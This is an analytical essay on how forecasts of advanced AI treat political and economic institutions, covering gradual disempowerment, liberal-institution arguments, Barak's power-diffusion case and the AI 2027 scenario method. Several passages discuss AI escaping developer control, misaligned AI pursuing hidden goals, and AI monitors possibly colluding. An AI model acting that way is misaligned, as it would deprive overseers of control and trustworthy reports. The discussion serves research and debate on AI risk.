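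The chance that all ten premises hold can be much higher if the premises are linked. Suppose effective government has a 50% chance of surviving, and each premise is 90% likely to hold if it survives and 30% likely if it doesn't. Each premise alone is still 60% likely, but the chance that all ten hold is now about 17% (0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, plus a negligible amount from the case where effective government doesn't survive).

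Kulveit defines a crucial consideration as one that can flip the result, but the calculation treats every failed premise as if it does flip the result. Whether AI systems count as consumers, for example, greatly affects who benefits from growth but hardly affects whether wages shrink as a share of income. If the premises are independent and each failure has only a one-in-four chance of overturning the result, the result still holds 35% of the time.

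| Ten premises, each 60% likely | Chance that the result survives |
|---|---|
| Independent, any failure overturns it | 0.6% |
| Independent, half of failures overturn it | 11% |
| Dependent on the survival of government, as above | 17% |
| Independent, a quarter of failures overturn it | 35% |
| All hold or fail together | 60% |

Dependence between the premises can also lower the probability that all ten hold. Kulveit points out that some economists rely on comparative advantage to keep people employed while also treating AI as capital that anyone can replicate. If two premises can't both be true, that probability is zero.

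Someone who gives each of ten independent premises a 95% chance of being true should give all ten together only about a 60% chance. In a discussion of the essay, Kulveit gave the central assumptions of *Capital in the 22nd Century* roughly a one in a hundred chance of holding, and those of his other target, a paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu, one in a thousand. These are his own judgments about particular premises, and a reader has to argue about each premise separately. Multiplying the probabilities gives a good reason to be wary of confident summaries, but it can't show that any given model is wrong.

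### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) had already described what might happen if institutions do change. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. This dependence is easy to miss because every known society has had it.

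The argument starts with the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and labor's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. People therefore get money mainly by working, and their spending guides what firms produce. As AI improves, a firm that hands over first its tasks and later its decisions to AI can undercut a rival that keeps people checking everything. Workers and employers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes people even less competitive. As wages fall, people lose power as customers. In the milder version, they remain comfortable but control a shrinking share of a booming economy. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

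Culture changes in a similar way. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, and those that ruined the people who held them tended to die out with them. Once AI systems write, recommend and increasingly consume much of the content that circulates, a belief can spread without doing people any good. AI systems can also try out new versions of a belief faster than people learn to resist them.

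States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that knows this has to be careful. If AI companies paid most of the tax and AI systems staffed the ministries and the police, the government would no longer need much of that caution.

Each change makes the others easier. If AI companies supply the revenue, a government has less reason to protect wages or schooling. If wages disappear, people live on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, and a public that gets its news and advice from AI may come to think it sensible to hand over more decisions. All of this can happen without any AI system seeking power, if firms, ministries and households keep choosing the cheaper or more pleasant option.

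### Do states need their citizens?

Much of the argument depends on the claim about states, which others also make. According to *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, AI that replaces labor reduces society's incentive to care about people and entrenches whoever already holds power. Kulveit and colleagues base their version on the work of the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive largely because rulers needed their subjects' work, taxes and military service. They also cite "rentier states", which rely on income from oil or similar sources, tax their citizens little and are less accountable to them.

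Norway has stayed a democracy through half a century of oil production, but it is a weak counterexample because it was a democracy before it found the oil and never stopped taxing its workers. Retired people are a harder case for the theory. They do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Elections can therefore protect people whose labor nobody needs, at least while officials, police and soldiers honor the results. No state has ever had machines as its police and soldiers, so the rentier states are suggestive evidence at best.

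In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes what elites might do once they no longer need anyone else. They would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a universal basic income, and they might withdraw into isolated households served by machines. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome.

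### Threats that a fixed state rules out

A forecaster who holds today's institutions fixed can still model a terrorist who designs a pathogen or an AI system that escapes its developer, but not harms that consist of institutions changing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent behind it and no defining event. It traces one route in which capable AI is widely used, people lose their jobs, and they can't afford to survive. A model that assumes the welfare state will always pay rules out that last step. Testing AI systems one by one may not reveal the danger either, because each could be doing what its owner asked.

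In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that much of this is a separate threat. Davidson points out that people will still own the capital when wages vanish, and can tax any income that AIs earn. Davidson accepts that states would lose their incentive to serve ordinary citizens, but thinks this would leave a few people with extreme power. Those few would probably lose control too only if the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their owners didn't share. Presidents and company heads with truthful AI advisers would see the danger coming, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment has been solved is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

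Kulveit has replied that formal power can become empty. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Kulveit expects organizations to build AI systems that serve the organization, which could leave its nominal head in a similar position. The comparison is flawed because English kings lost much of their power through civil war, an execution and a revolution, and knew they were losing it. Davidson is more convincing about the people at the top. But rule by a few over a population they don't need is still a catastrophe, and a forecaster who assumes that the state will keep serving its citizens will leave that outcome out of the forecast.

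The gradual story also has fixed premises. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kulveit and colleagues project current trends while taking present social attitudes for granted. In Jedlička's view, they include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that would slow it, so the society they describe slides toward disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects conflict, possibly before the technology arrives. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, people who expect AI to make them powerless may strike, riot or vote for a ban while they still have power. The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and regulation and explain why automated policing and lobbying might defeat them. But they say much more about why resistance would fail than about when it might succeed.

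### The economists' replies

Kulveit accepts narrow models with explicit assumptions, and economists can reply that some of their models fit that description. Trammell and Patel, for example, say they are exploring what follows if one accepts the economist Thomas Piketty's model of inequality and believes that AI will make growth depend on capital. In their subtitle, however, they call Piketty "probably right about the future", and many people will remember only that. Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, is more careful. After repeatedly losing track of the parts of the argument, Albrecht picks out two claims and addresses only those.

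Kulveit thinks that stating "we assume that alignment works and that law and markets survive" would still leave unclear what the AI systems are aligned to, though it would seem to meet most of his complaint. He imagines a philanthropist who sets up an AI-run foundation to advance science and reinvest everything it earns. The AI does exactly what the founder wanted, and a growing fortune passes out of human control.

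Another reply is that people have often wrongly predicted a break with the past. Kulveit concedes that assuming continuity mostly worked for earlier technologies, including those that put most of humanity's knowledge online for free. The steady labor share is good evidence for the economists. But each of those technologies left people with plenty of work that machines couldn't do, and AGI by definition might not. Carvalho also disputes how much continuity there was, since the industrial revolution caused political upheaval and rich countries responded by building welfare states. A forecast made in 1800 that correctly ruled out permanent mass unemployment would still have been wrong if it assumed that government would stay the same.

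The remaining worry is that a forecaster who drops every premise has nothing to forecast with. In Mowshowitz's collection of responses, Albrecht admits to having no good intuition about the distant future and so thinks it reasonable to build from the basics. In the same collection, Seb Krier, an AI policy researcher, says that all long-range predictions accumulate assumptions, any of which could materially change the answer. This applies to Kulveit as well. *Gradual Disempowerment* is built on six core claims, and if each had a 60% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all six hold would be under 5%. That would be an unfair way to judge the paper, because the claims support one another and the first is close to common sense, but economists can say the same about their premises.

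Forecasters can relax their assumptions about institutions one at a time. An economist could keep Trammell and Patel's equations and add a 1% chance each year that a government or an AI seizes a given fortune. That fortune would then have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries. The model would still predict great inequality for a while, but it would no longer predict that the heirs of today's rich eventually own nearly everything.

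### From economists to AI developers

Kulveit's evidence is about economists, and not all of them fit the description. Carvalho is an exception, and *Gradual Disempowerment* itself draws on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz about machines that replace workers. *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* makes a similar critique, but its author says in a comment that economists are no more to blame than other groups, including many of the people trying to build AGI.

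The charge applies most easily to writing about how people will live on AI wealth. *On owning galaxies* criticizes Patel and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, among others, for supposing that today's shares will one day buy moons and galaxies. In a reply, one reader defends the survival of property as one scenario among many, arguing that AI systems might keep following their developers' specifications, which needn't include redistributing everyone's wealth. The reader uses the premise reasonably, openly saying that it might fail.

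This criticism applies less well to forecasts of AI takeover, because the forecasters generally don't expect property law to survive one. These forecasts can simplify in a different way, by having courts, markets and ministries work much as they do now until the AI defeats them. Kulveit and colleagues complain that risk scenarios usually show a fairly sudden loss of control, which leaves little room for institutions to decay first. But they and Davidson also belong to the AI safety community, so at least some of its members have noticed the omission and are arguing about it in public.

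## The view that liberal institutions are a sound premise

Kulveit thinks many forecasters rely too much on today's institutions, but Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, think longtermists should rely more on markets and democracy when they forecast the far future. Longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future and try to influence it. They often describe the path to a good future as narrow, meaning that one early mistake could fix bad values in place or leave a few people owning most of space. Goldstein and Salib reply that liberal societies have already come through industrialization, electrification and the atomic age, in ways nobody could have predicted in detail.

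Proponents of this view mainly recommend liberal institutions rather than predict that they will last. Markets and democracy could be the best institutions for the far future and still disappear by 2040. But some of the proponents' arguments are also predictions that a forecaster can use or dispute, such as the claim that voters who lose their jobs to AI will make governments redistribute the profits.

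### Eight standard arguments

Goldstein and Salib ask which institutions are likely to lead to good outcomes rather than what an ideal future would contain. They start from three standard arguments for markets and five for democracy. Each argument depends on certain conditions, so they ask whether advanced AI, explosive industrial growth or the settlement of space would undermine those conditions. In a podcast interview, they said their "null hypothesis" was that today's liberal institutions may already hold most of the answers.

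| Standard argument | What might break it | Goldstein and Salib's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Prices bring out what people know and want | An AI planner that could gather the same information | Mostly holds |
| Markets move goods to those who value them most | Monopoly, pollution, costly deals, short-sighted owners | Holds, and cheaper deals may strengthen it |
| Competition produces innovation | New ideas running out | Holds, and a planner might do no better even then |
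| Voting pools what voters know | Technology that predicts better than voters do | Weaker |
| Leaders who need many votes provide public goods | Public goods losing their importance | Unchanged |
| Elections make promises by the rich to the poor believable | The risk of revolt falling to zero | Uncertain, possibly stronger |
| Voters can remove bad rulers | Nothing they identify | Stronger |
| People with different values can compromise | A much wider range of minds and goals | Stronger |

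An AI could process far more data than any Soviet planner, but some of the information it would need to replace market prices may not exist until people choose. A renter, for example, may not know how much a quiet street is worth to her until she has to choose between two apartments at different rents. This argument for market prices is weaker if an AI comes to know her well enough to predict the choice.

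Calling an institution "stronger" often means only that it would be more useful. For example, Goldstein and Salib think the power to vote out bad rulers will matter more once a dictator might live for centuries. That is a good reason to want elections, but it doesn't stop the dictator from abolishing them.

### Who ends up owning space

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry that whoever first reaches the resources of space will keep them, leaving control in very few hands. If so, the standard case for markets would lose one of its conditions, competition. A monopolist sells less and charges more than competing firms would.

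Goldstein and Salib argue that a company that claimed every metal-rich asteroid within reach would earn nothing from metal it left unmined, so it would sell or lease to whoever could make the most of it. If it held out for a higher price, that price would give others a reason to invent a substitute, which might make the hoard worthless. Others could also profit by finding better ways to use the metal. If the company still had too much power, a democratic government could break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. In the interview, Goldstein and Salib also doubted that anyone could monopolize solar power in space, because newcomers could add their own collectors.

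This is a good argument against permanent monopoly but a weak one against permanent inequality. A company that sells its asteroids at a fair price is still as wealthy as before. Rockefeller grew richer after the breakup of Standard Oil, as shares in the successor companies rose. Trammell and Patel's forecast, in which nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, doesn't depend on a monopoly. Goldstein and Salib rely on taxes and transfers to address inequality, and in the interview they treated it as a comparatively boring problem with a known solution. So their case for markets depends on a government that can tax the asteroid company and on voters who can make it do so.

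### Why a leader would serve the voters

Their main reason to expect such a government is selectorate theory, a political science model in which leaders want to stay in power and act according to whose support they need. As an invented example, suppose a leader can either hand out $1 billion to her supporters or spend it on hospitals worth $1,000 to every resident. If she needs only 1,000 supporters, such as generals and party officials, she does better to give each of them $1 million in cash. If she needs 10 million voters, the cash comes to only $100 each, so the hospitals win her more support. The two options are equally good for her supporters when she needs one million of them.

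Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this incentive to serve the public would weaken in the far future. In the interview, however, they accepted that loyal AI bureaucrats and soldiers could make autocracy more competitive by removing the leader's need for human supporters. The theory depends on how many supporters a leader needs. If AI lets her stay in office with the help of 1,000 people, the theory predicts that she will go back to paying supporters cash and close the hospitals. The argument shows why a leader who has to win elections will serve the public, but it doesn't show that leaders will still have to win elections.

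Goldstein and Salib also use a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. When a revolt threatens, the rich want to prevent it by promising higher taxes and transfers, but the poor expect them to break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable, because the rich can't easily take the vote back. If AI-run police made revolt hopeless, the rich would have no reason to promise anything. Goldstein and Salib reply that cheap new weapons might make citizens more dangerous to their rulers, and that AI systems with goals of their own might demand transfers too. But if a government pays AI systems to keep the peace, unemployed people who can't threaten anyone gain nothing.

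Goldstein and Salib have a better reply to the fear of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI taxes to oil states that neglect their citizens. Goldstein and Salib point out that the economic theory of such states requires income from abroad, which a government can collect with help from only a few citizens. Taxes on domestic AI companies would come from owners who could refuse to pay or threaten to shut down production. This corrects the theoretical argument, but the protection depends on who the owners are. If there were only a few, their threats might put pressure on the government without helping anyone else. Goldstein and Salib add that even if one private company owned all the AI, voters could choose to tax or seize it, which again assumes that elections still decide who governs.

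### The comparison with Marx

Goldstein and Salib compare longtermists to Karl Marx, who also lived at the start of a radical economic change. Marx saw real pressures toward lower wages and concentrated capital, projected them forward and predicted a crisis that would require a different kind of society. Wages today are far higher than in his time, inequality is lower and more people share political power. Goldstein and Salib think Marx went wrong because he couldn't foresee how liberal institutions would respond.

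The comparison is a useful warning against extrapolating one trend while assuming that nobody will react to it. But it also counts against assuming that institutions will stay the same, because much of what proved Marx wrong, including the welfare state and votes for most workers, didn't exist when he was writing in the 1850s.

Workers in Marx's day also had the power that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take away, since factories couldn't run without them. An interview by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses whether 20th-century social democracy depended on 20th-century technology. If it did depend on that technology, because mass production required a mass workforce, then Marx's failure is weak evidence about an economy that can run without workers.

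The historical record is also less reassuring than a list of the upheavals that liberal institutions survived. Germany and Italy industrialized, held elections and then became dictatorships between the world wars. Parties that claimed to follow Marx took power in Russia and China. Liberal institutions have often recovered or spread since then, but partly because liberal countries won wars, and a forecaster can't assume they will win the next one.

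This matters for what longtermists call value lock-in, in which one set of values permanently controls the future. Goldstein and Salib note that the leading argument for lock-in assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, and that no such institution has ever existed. They see no obvious path to such dominance if AGI emerges in liberal democracies. Forethought's interview *When will AI transform the physical world?* considers a possible path, in which robots building more robots let a leading country outgrow the rest of the world. It also discusses why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in such an industrial boom even if they lose the race to AGI.

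### Are longtermists faint-hearted liberals?

Longtermists rarely propose anything openly illiberal. Goldstein and Salib call some longtermists "faint-hearted" liberals because a few of their proposals sound liberal in the abstract but might require illiberal measures.

MacAskill uses the term "viatopia" for an intermediate society that is well placed to reach a wonderful future, formally defined as one whose expected value is at least 50% of a guaranteed best outcome. Goldstein and Salib imagine a well-meaning group that could seize power and end democracy, with a 20% chance of producing such a society. If failure is worth nothing, the coup is worth 0.20 × 50%, or 10% of the best outcome, while keeping markets and democracy would certainly yield 45%. The coup is much worse on average, but it is the only plan with any chance of meeting the 50% threshold. The example shows a danger in the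 definition, though MacAskill doesn't recommend coups and proposes guarding against them.

Goldstein and Salib's other example is the long reflection, a period, perhaps lasting centuries, in which humanity would debate what it values before doing anything irreversible. At 3% annual growth, an economy becomes more than 350 times larger in 200 years. Goldstein and Salib doubt that society could pause to deliberate during such a change, so someone might have to block the growth, perhaps by banning AI development or the settlement of space. They think liberal societies are already having a long reflection if the term means only that people keep arguing while life goes on.

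If the charge is right, it complicates the claim that the field shares a liberal bias. Longtermists can share a liberal preference for elections and free speech while doubting that either will get humanity through the arrival of AGI. Correcting that pessimism would mean telling them to expect more of voters and courts, which is the opposite of Kulveit's advice to economists.

But the charge may be overstated. Goldstein and Salib say they aren't certain that longtermists disagree with them, and they praise MacAskill's proposals to extend the rule of law to space and give citizens access to AI advisers. Andreas Schmidt, in *The Freedom of Future People*, also argues that longtermists should be liberals, especially when they are unsure about facts and morality. Goldstein is a visiting scholar at Forethought, which published much of the work he and Salib criticize.

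Goldstein and Salib also accept that liberal institutions may need radical changes. If every AI system had a vote, anyone with enough computing power could create a majority of voters. They suggest capping the AI share of the total vote, limiting how fast AI systems may reproduce, or denying the vote to systems that merely repeat their owners' wishes. An essay quoted in *Notes on dynamism, power, and virtue* also favors decentralized power, but expects that the system preserving it will probably differ from ours as much as ours does from feudalism. These writers therefore don't support forecasts that assume the institutions of 2026 will continue unchanged.

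### A developer's case for spreading power

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak (2026) supposes that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly and looks for the likely causes. Barak is a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, and says he speaks for neither. The causes he considers include terrorists misusing AI, AI escaping control, a few people taking over a democracy, and authoritarian countries gaining power over democratic ones. He thinks the most likely is a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures combine as they did before the First World War.

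Barak openly takes democracy as a premise and also examines what happens if it fails. He considers a permanent underclass impossible as long as the American system of government survives, because voters in both parties dislike AI and few politicians are strict believers in free markets. But he takes seriously the fear that the system won't survive. AI agents working for a tax agency would not resign or talk to a journalist if a president ordered them to target opponents, and Congress and the courts have been slower than the executive branch to adapt to AI.

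Because he fears concentrated power, he is wary of safety measures that reduce competition among AI companies, limit the best models to a chosen few or hand more control to a supposedly good AI. He accepts restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that merging the leading companies into one project would cut the chance of AI escaping control from 10% to 6%, but raise the chance of a small group seizing power from 3% to 9%. Someone who models only the first risk would support the merger. But if the two disasters can't both happen, the merger raises the total risk from 13% to 15%.

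Barak applies the same reasoning to the character of AI systems. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models includes guidance on avoiding harmful concentrations of power. Barak shares this aim but expects relying on a model's character to fail, partly because a model on a classified network has too little information about the outside world to recognize a coup. He would rather give strong AI systems to oversight bodies, the press and ordinary citizens. An AI monitor could read secret files that officials would never show a human inspector, because someone can erase its memory afterward.

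He is open to a pause in AI development if governments can verify it, but worries that intrusive inspections would concentrate power. A pause might also protect the leading companies from newcomers, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the position of countries that already had the bomb. In his example of a hot mess, a terrorist attack leads the US government to reserve the best models for national security and AI research. China responds with a secret program, and eventually one side is tempted to strike first.

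The case for wide access depends heavily on Barak's technical belief that today's models misread instructions or pursue them too eagerly, but mostly don't work in secret toward unrelated goals. If so, one model can monitor another without much risk that they will collude. If that stopped being true, as Barak accepts it might, releasing powerful models widely would be much more dangerous and restricting them would look better. Distrusting limits on competition and access also suits Barak's employer, OpenAI, which sells access to its models. This doesn't make him wrong, but his argument would be more persuasive from someone whose employer stood to lose by it.

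### The objection from the right

Goldstein, Salib and Barak all want liberal institutions to survive. Some people who work on AI safety think liberal premises leave out things worth protecting. They are few, and *Making a conservative case for alignment* cites a survey in which fewer than 2% of effective altruists and alignment researchers identified as conservative.

Richard Ngo, in *Applying right-wing frames to AGI (geo)politics*, recommends three ideas from the right. Ngo used to research alignment and governance at DeepMind and OpenAI and now works independently. His first idea concerns equality. He expects enormous gaps in ability to open between unaided people, people who use AI well, genetically engineered people and AI systems themselves. He wants societies designed for unequal members, though he admits he can't yet summarize what this implies. Ngo takes his starting point from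 Nathan Cofnas, who writes about cognitive differences between groups. One commenter objected that Cofnas's claims about race rest on bogus science and are unnecessary to the subject.

Ngo's case for protectionism is more developed. A small country that opens its markets to a much larger one gets richer at first, but foreigners may later own its companies and influence its government. Ngo thinks the whole human economy will soon be in the small country's position, facing products and companies run by AI. He would accept slower growth in return for control, and would stop firms from basing their AI systems in lightly regulated countries while selling to everyone else. Goldstein and Salib want AI systems with goals of their own to have legal rights and take part in markets, whereas Ngo sees open trade with AI-run companies as a way for people to lose power.

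Ngo also defends national loyalty. A fully automated country could grow rich and win wars without benefiting any of its people, so he thinks a government needs to be clear about whose interests it serves. He extends this to culture, looking for a non-coercive way for a nation to hold its own debates before AI systems become the most persuasive participants. On this view, a forecaster who measures success by GDP or by the lead over China could fail to notice that a country no longer benefits its people.

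Some commenters defended liberalism. One called it the only framework with a chance of producing a stable consensus and wanted every proposal to give up a freedom to be justified, but granted that AGI might be a strong justification. Another replied that liberalism lets people with different values live together because they gain by trading, and that this arrangement stops working if AI can do everything without them. An Australian reader feared that an American government with AGI would put its own citizens first, with terrible consequences for everyone else.

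Critics of Ngo's protectionism pointed out that Qing China restricted trade and that much smaller industrial countries came to dominate it. Ngo had expected this objection, and argues that the United States and China together could deter other countries from deploying power-seeking AI if the two trust each other. His remedy therefore requires the two main rivals to stop racing, which many forecasters assume they won't do.

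In *A Conservative Vision for AI Alignment*, posted in August 2025, David Manheim and a co-author describe conservatives as people who generally want to keep social rules as they are, and liberals as people who want to remove barriers unless someone can justify them. They think most plans for alignment are liberal in this sense, because in those plans a successful AI would satisfy everyone's preferences and make disagreements disappear. Their example is a teenager whose AI offers virtual challenges that feel deeply meaningful, while nobody ever tells him no. They argue that limits and unresolved conflicts give life some of its meaning, and they call removing all the pain that comes with them "cultural anesthesia".

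The threat in this essay is that a community, such as a religious one, might dissolve because its members, one at a time, accept something more pleasant from an AI system. Unlike after a takeover or a pandemic, nobody would be poorer or less free, and a liberal forecaster might record the result as a success. The proposed remedy is AI that helps communities keep their norms and settle their disputes, and that sometimes disagrees with its users. Here, people's political values affect the threat model by shaping what they count as harm, even if everyone agrees on what will happen.

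Several commenters thought the essay was unfair to its targets, which include coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky predicts a good deal of agreement but designed the idea to handle cases where people still disagree. The same commenter asked whether an objection to resolving conflict efficiently would also rule out mediation and markets. Manheim answered that he objects to solutions that bypass the people involved. The essay scored 25 points on LessWrong. Its sequel scored 14, while another of Manheim's posts from the same week of October scored 66. Some readers suspected tribal voting against conservatives, but the low scores could also reflect doubts about the argument.

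The hardest objection was an economic one from a commenter, who argued that groups that keep their old rules will lose resources to groups that adapt. Only an unbeatable world power could then protect them, the commenter said, and conservatives would hardly want one. Manheim replied that the essay hadn't claimed the old norms could survive, and that he and his co-author were first trying to work out which future to want. But a community that wants to keep its customs will need protection if its neighbors grow rich by dropping theirs, and the essay doesn't say who would provide it.

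## The view that detailed scenarios expose assumptions and test them

The commenter who doubted that Manheim's traditional communities could survive beside richer neighbors found a weakness in the essay by asking what would happen next. The AI Futures Project makes forecasts by asking the same question. Its members write the future as a story, a few months at a time, and decide at each step what companies and governments would do. They argue that this exposes an author's assumptions. For example, someone who writes a scene in which the president learns of a dangerous AI system has to decide what the president does.

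*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional leading American company, OpenBrain, that keeps the White House informed in early 2027 because nobody else could stop it. According to a note, Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. This is a sweeping claim about American government, and because it is explicit, a political scientist who disagrees can challenge it directly.

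Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, gave further reasons in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Writing out a possibility in full can reveal plot holes, or show that each step of a crazy-sounding future makes sense. It also helps people who argue in abstractions such as "fast takeoff" see whether they are picturing the same events.

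### How the authors made AI 2027

Eli Lifland, another co-author, told Daniel Filan in *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, that he wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined around the middle of the year, Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging.

To write *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project described the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote that, and continued until it reached an ending. It then discarded the story and started again. The website version describes one such restart, while the original document mentions many. In an earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) had explained that he worked forward because most authors choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, but real events have no ending to aim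 for.

Writing a scenario forward from the present doesn't remove a premise that its writers apply at every step. Lifland told Filan that he and his coauthors tried to write a hopeful ending in which countries slow down for long enough to make AI safe, but struggled to find geopolitical assumptions they believed. He considers this a valuable discovery. It might be, or it might only show that a few people with similar ideas about Washington and Beijing couldn't imagine a deal, and they can't tell which from their own failure to write the story.

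About 25 tabletop exercises also informed the scenario. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a version in which 8 to 14 people play for four hours. Play starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen it. In some games governments leave power to the leading company, in some a move by China or another player leads to an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war.

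The exercises test what governments might do after April 2027, but they can't test whether governments would have intervened earlier, because the game starts too late. The AI Futures Project defends the starting point by arguing that major government intervention is unlikely before someone automates AI research, and that the race seems to be tightening. Every player has to accept this political forecast before the game begins.

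### Who read the drafts

More than 100 people commented on the drafts, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and technical work. *About Us* puts the number higher, in the hundreds, and thanks 79 of them by name. Many of the 79 are well known in AI safety, such as Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and William MacAskill, and others worked for AI companies. The list also includes Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic of current AI methods, the economist Anton Korinek, Helen Toner, who has studied China's AI industry, and Samuel Hammond of a center-right think tank. Players in the exercises included congressional staff, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

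This group is more varied than the phrase "AI safety community" suggests, though it is clearly centered on that community. The more widely the group shared a premise, the less likely its comments were to reveal it. If the authors had picked 100 people at random from a pool in which 3% would question a premise, the chance that nobody raised it would be only about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰). If nobody in the pool doubted the premise, asking 100 people would be no more likely to reveal it than asking one. Even when three readers out of 100 question a premise, it can easily stay in the story.

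At least one outside forecasting company, FutureSearch, objected to the scenario's political assumptions. It studied the models behind the scenario and concluded that AI able to replace the best programmers would take longer to arrive, partly because of government intervention. A year later, its forecasters found many of the scenario's predictions uncomfortably close to reality, including some about the US government, and began revising their own forecasts.

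Detail also makes a scenario harder to revise than a spreadsheet forecast, where changing a date takes a minute. Lifland told Filan that moving the main events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the team's later timing forecasts led to few changes in the text.

After publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. An outside project, the *AI 2027 Tracker*, follows 53 of the scenario's predictions. Few political commentators offer rewards for correcting them or write anything that outsiders could check in this way.

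### Scenario scrutiny

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project extended the method from forecasts to policies. Under "scenario scrutiny", anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The project's staff expect many proposals to fail this test. A call for "democratic, multinational development of AGI" may turn out to have no content beyond pleasant words. Anyone who plans to beat China to AGI has to explain what the United States would do with its lead before China caught up.

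Their main test for hidden optimism is whether the scenario's world is in equilibrium, meaning that each actor is doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a plan works only because some government ignores an obvious advantage, the author has to explain why the government would ignore it.

The group found a gap in its own plan this way. In the scenario it was writing as advice to the US government, it wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development before either built an AI that outperforms the best programmers. It then noticed that neither country could check whether the other was cheating, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. The group added a crash program earlier in the story to develop that technology, and moved verification up its list of policies for the real world.

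Some invented numbers show why checking matters so much. Suppose a government values a mutual pause at 6, a secret lead over a rival that has paused at 10, and an open race at 2. If inspectors catch it cheating, the rival starts racing again and the government gets 2. With a chance d of getting caught, cheating is worth

10(1 − d) + 2d = 10 − 8d

Keeping the agreement is worth 6 to the government, so it does better by cheating unless inspectors catch at least 50% of cheating. If it valued a secret lead at 22, that threshold would rise to 80%. But if its leaders feared the technology and valued a secret lead at only 5, they would keep the agreement even without inspections.

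The result therefore depends on what the leaders are assumed to want, which is another political premise. The AI Futures Project writes that countries "would be racing to AGI by default", so its version of the test assumes governments that highly value being ahead. An author who assumed frightened governments could run the same test and find the race implausible.

A reader objected that the test fails for leaders such as Donald Trump, who may act against the national interest out of pride or whim. The AI Futures Project replied that it doesn't believe the world is in equilibrium, and that a plan may assume irrational behavior if its author openly argues for that assumption. This is a reasonable answer, but it leaves the hard part, predicting the leader, to the author's judgment. Another reader pointed out that every scenario makes assumptions about who has the authority to decide and who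 can overrule them. The equilibrium test can miss such assumptions because an official may have a strong incentive to order a pause but no legal power to do so.

### Vivid detail and the missing alternatives

Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to come true but can make it feel more likely. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. They asked another group to estimate the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability on average, although an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break alone. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by giving a reason for it.

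The AI Futures Project acknowledges this risk and adds that a story can't easily show which parts its authors are sure of. It responds with notes, supplements with numerical forecasts, and a second ending. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander observes that many people missed the supplements. In November 2025 the group added a note to its website saying that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI and that its median estimates were somewhat later. By then the year in the title had already influenced many people's understanding of the forecast.

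Lifland told Filan that if an author always writes down the most likely next event, the story will contain too few surprises. A political shock with a 3% chance of happening each month probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52% (1 − 0.97²⁴). Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably should have included more such surprises. Coups, wars and sudden changes of leader are events of this kind, so an author who always picks the most likely next event can end up with a story in which today's institutions survive, even if the author thinks they may well fall. Kulveit's complaint about economists could therefore apply to a scenario even if nobody assumed that institutions are permanent.

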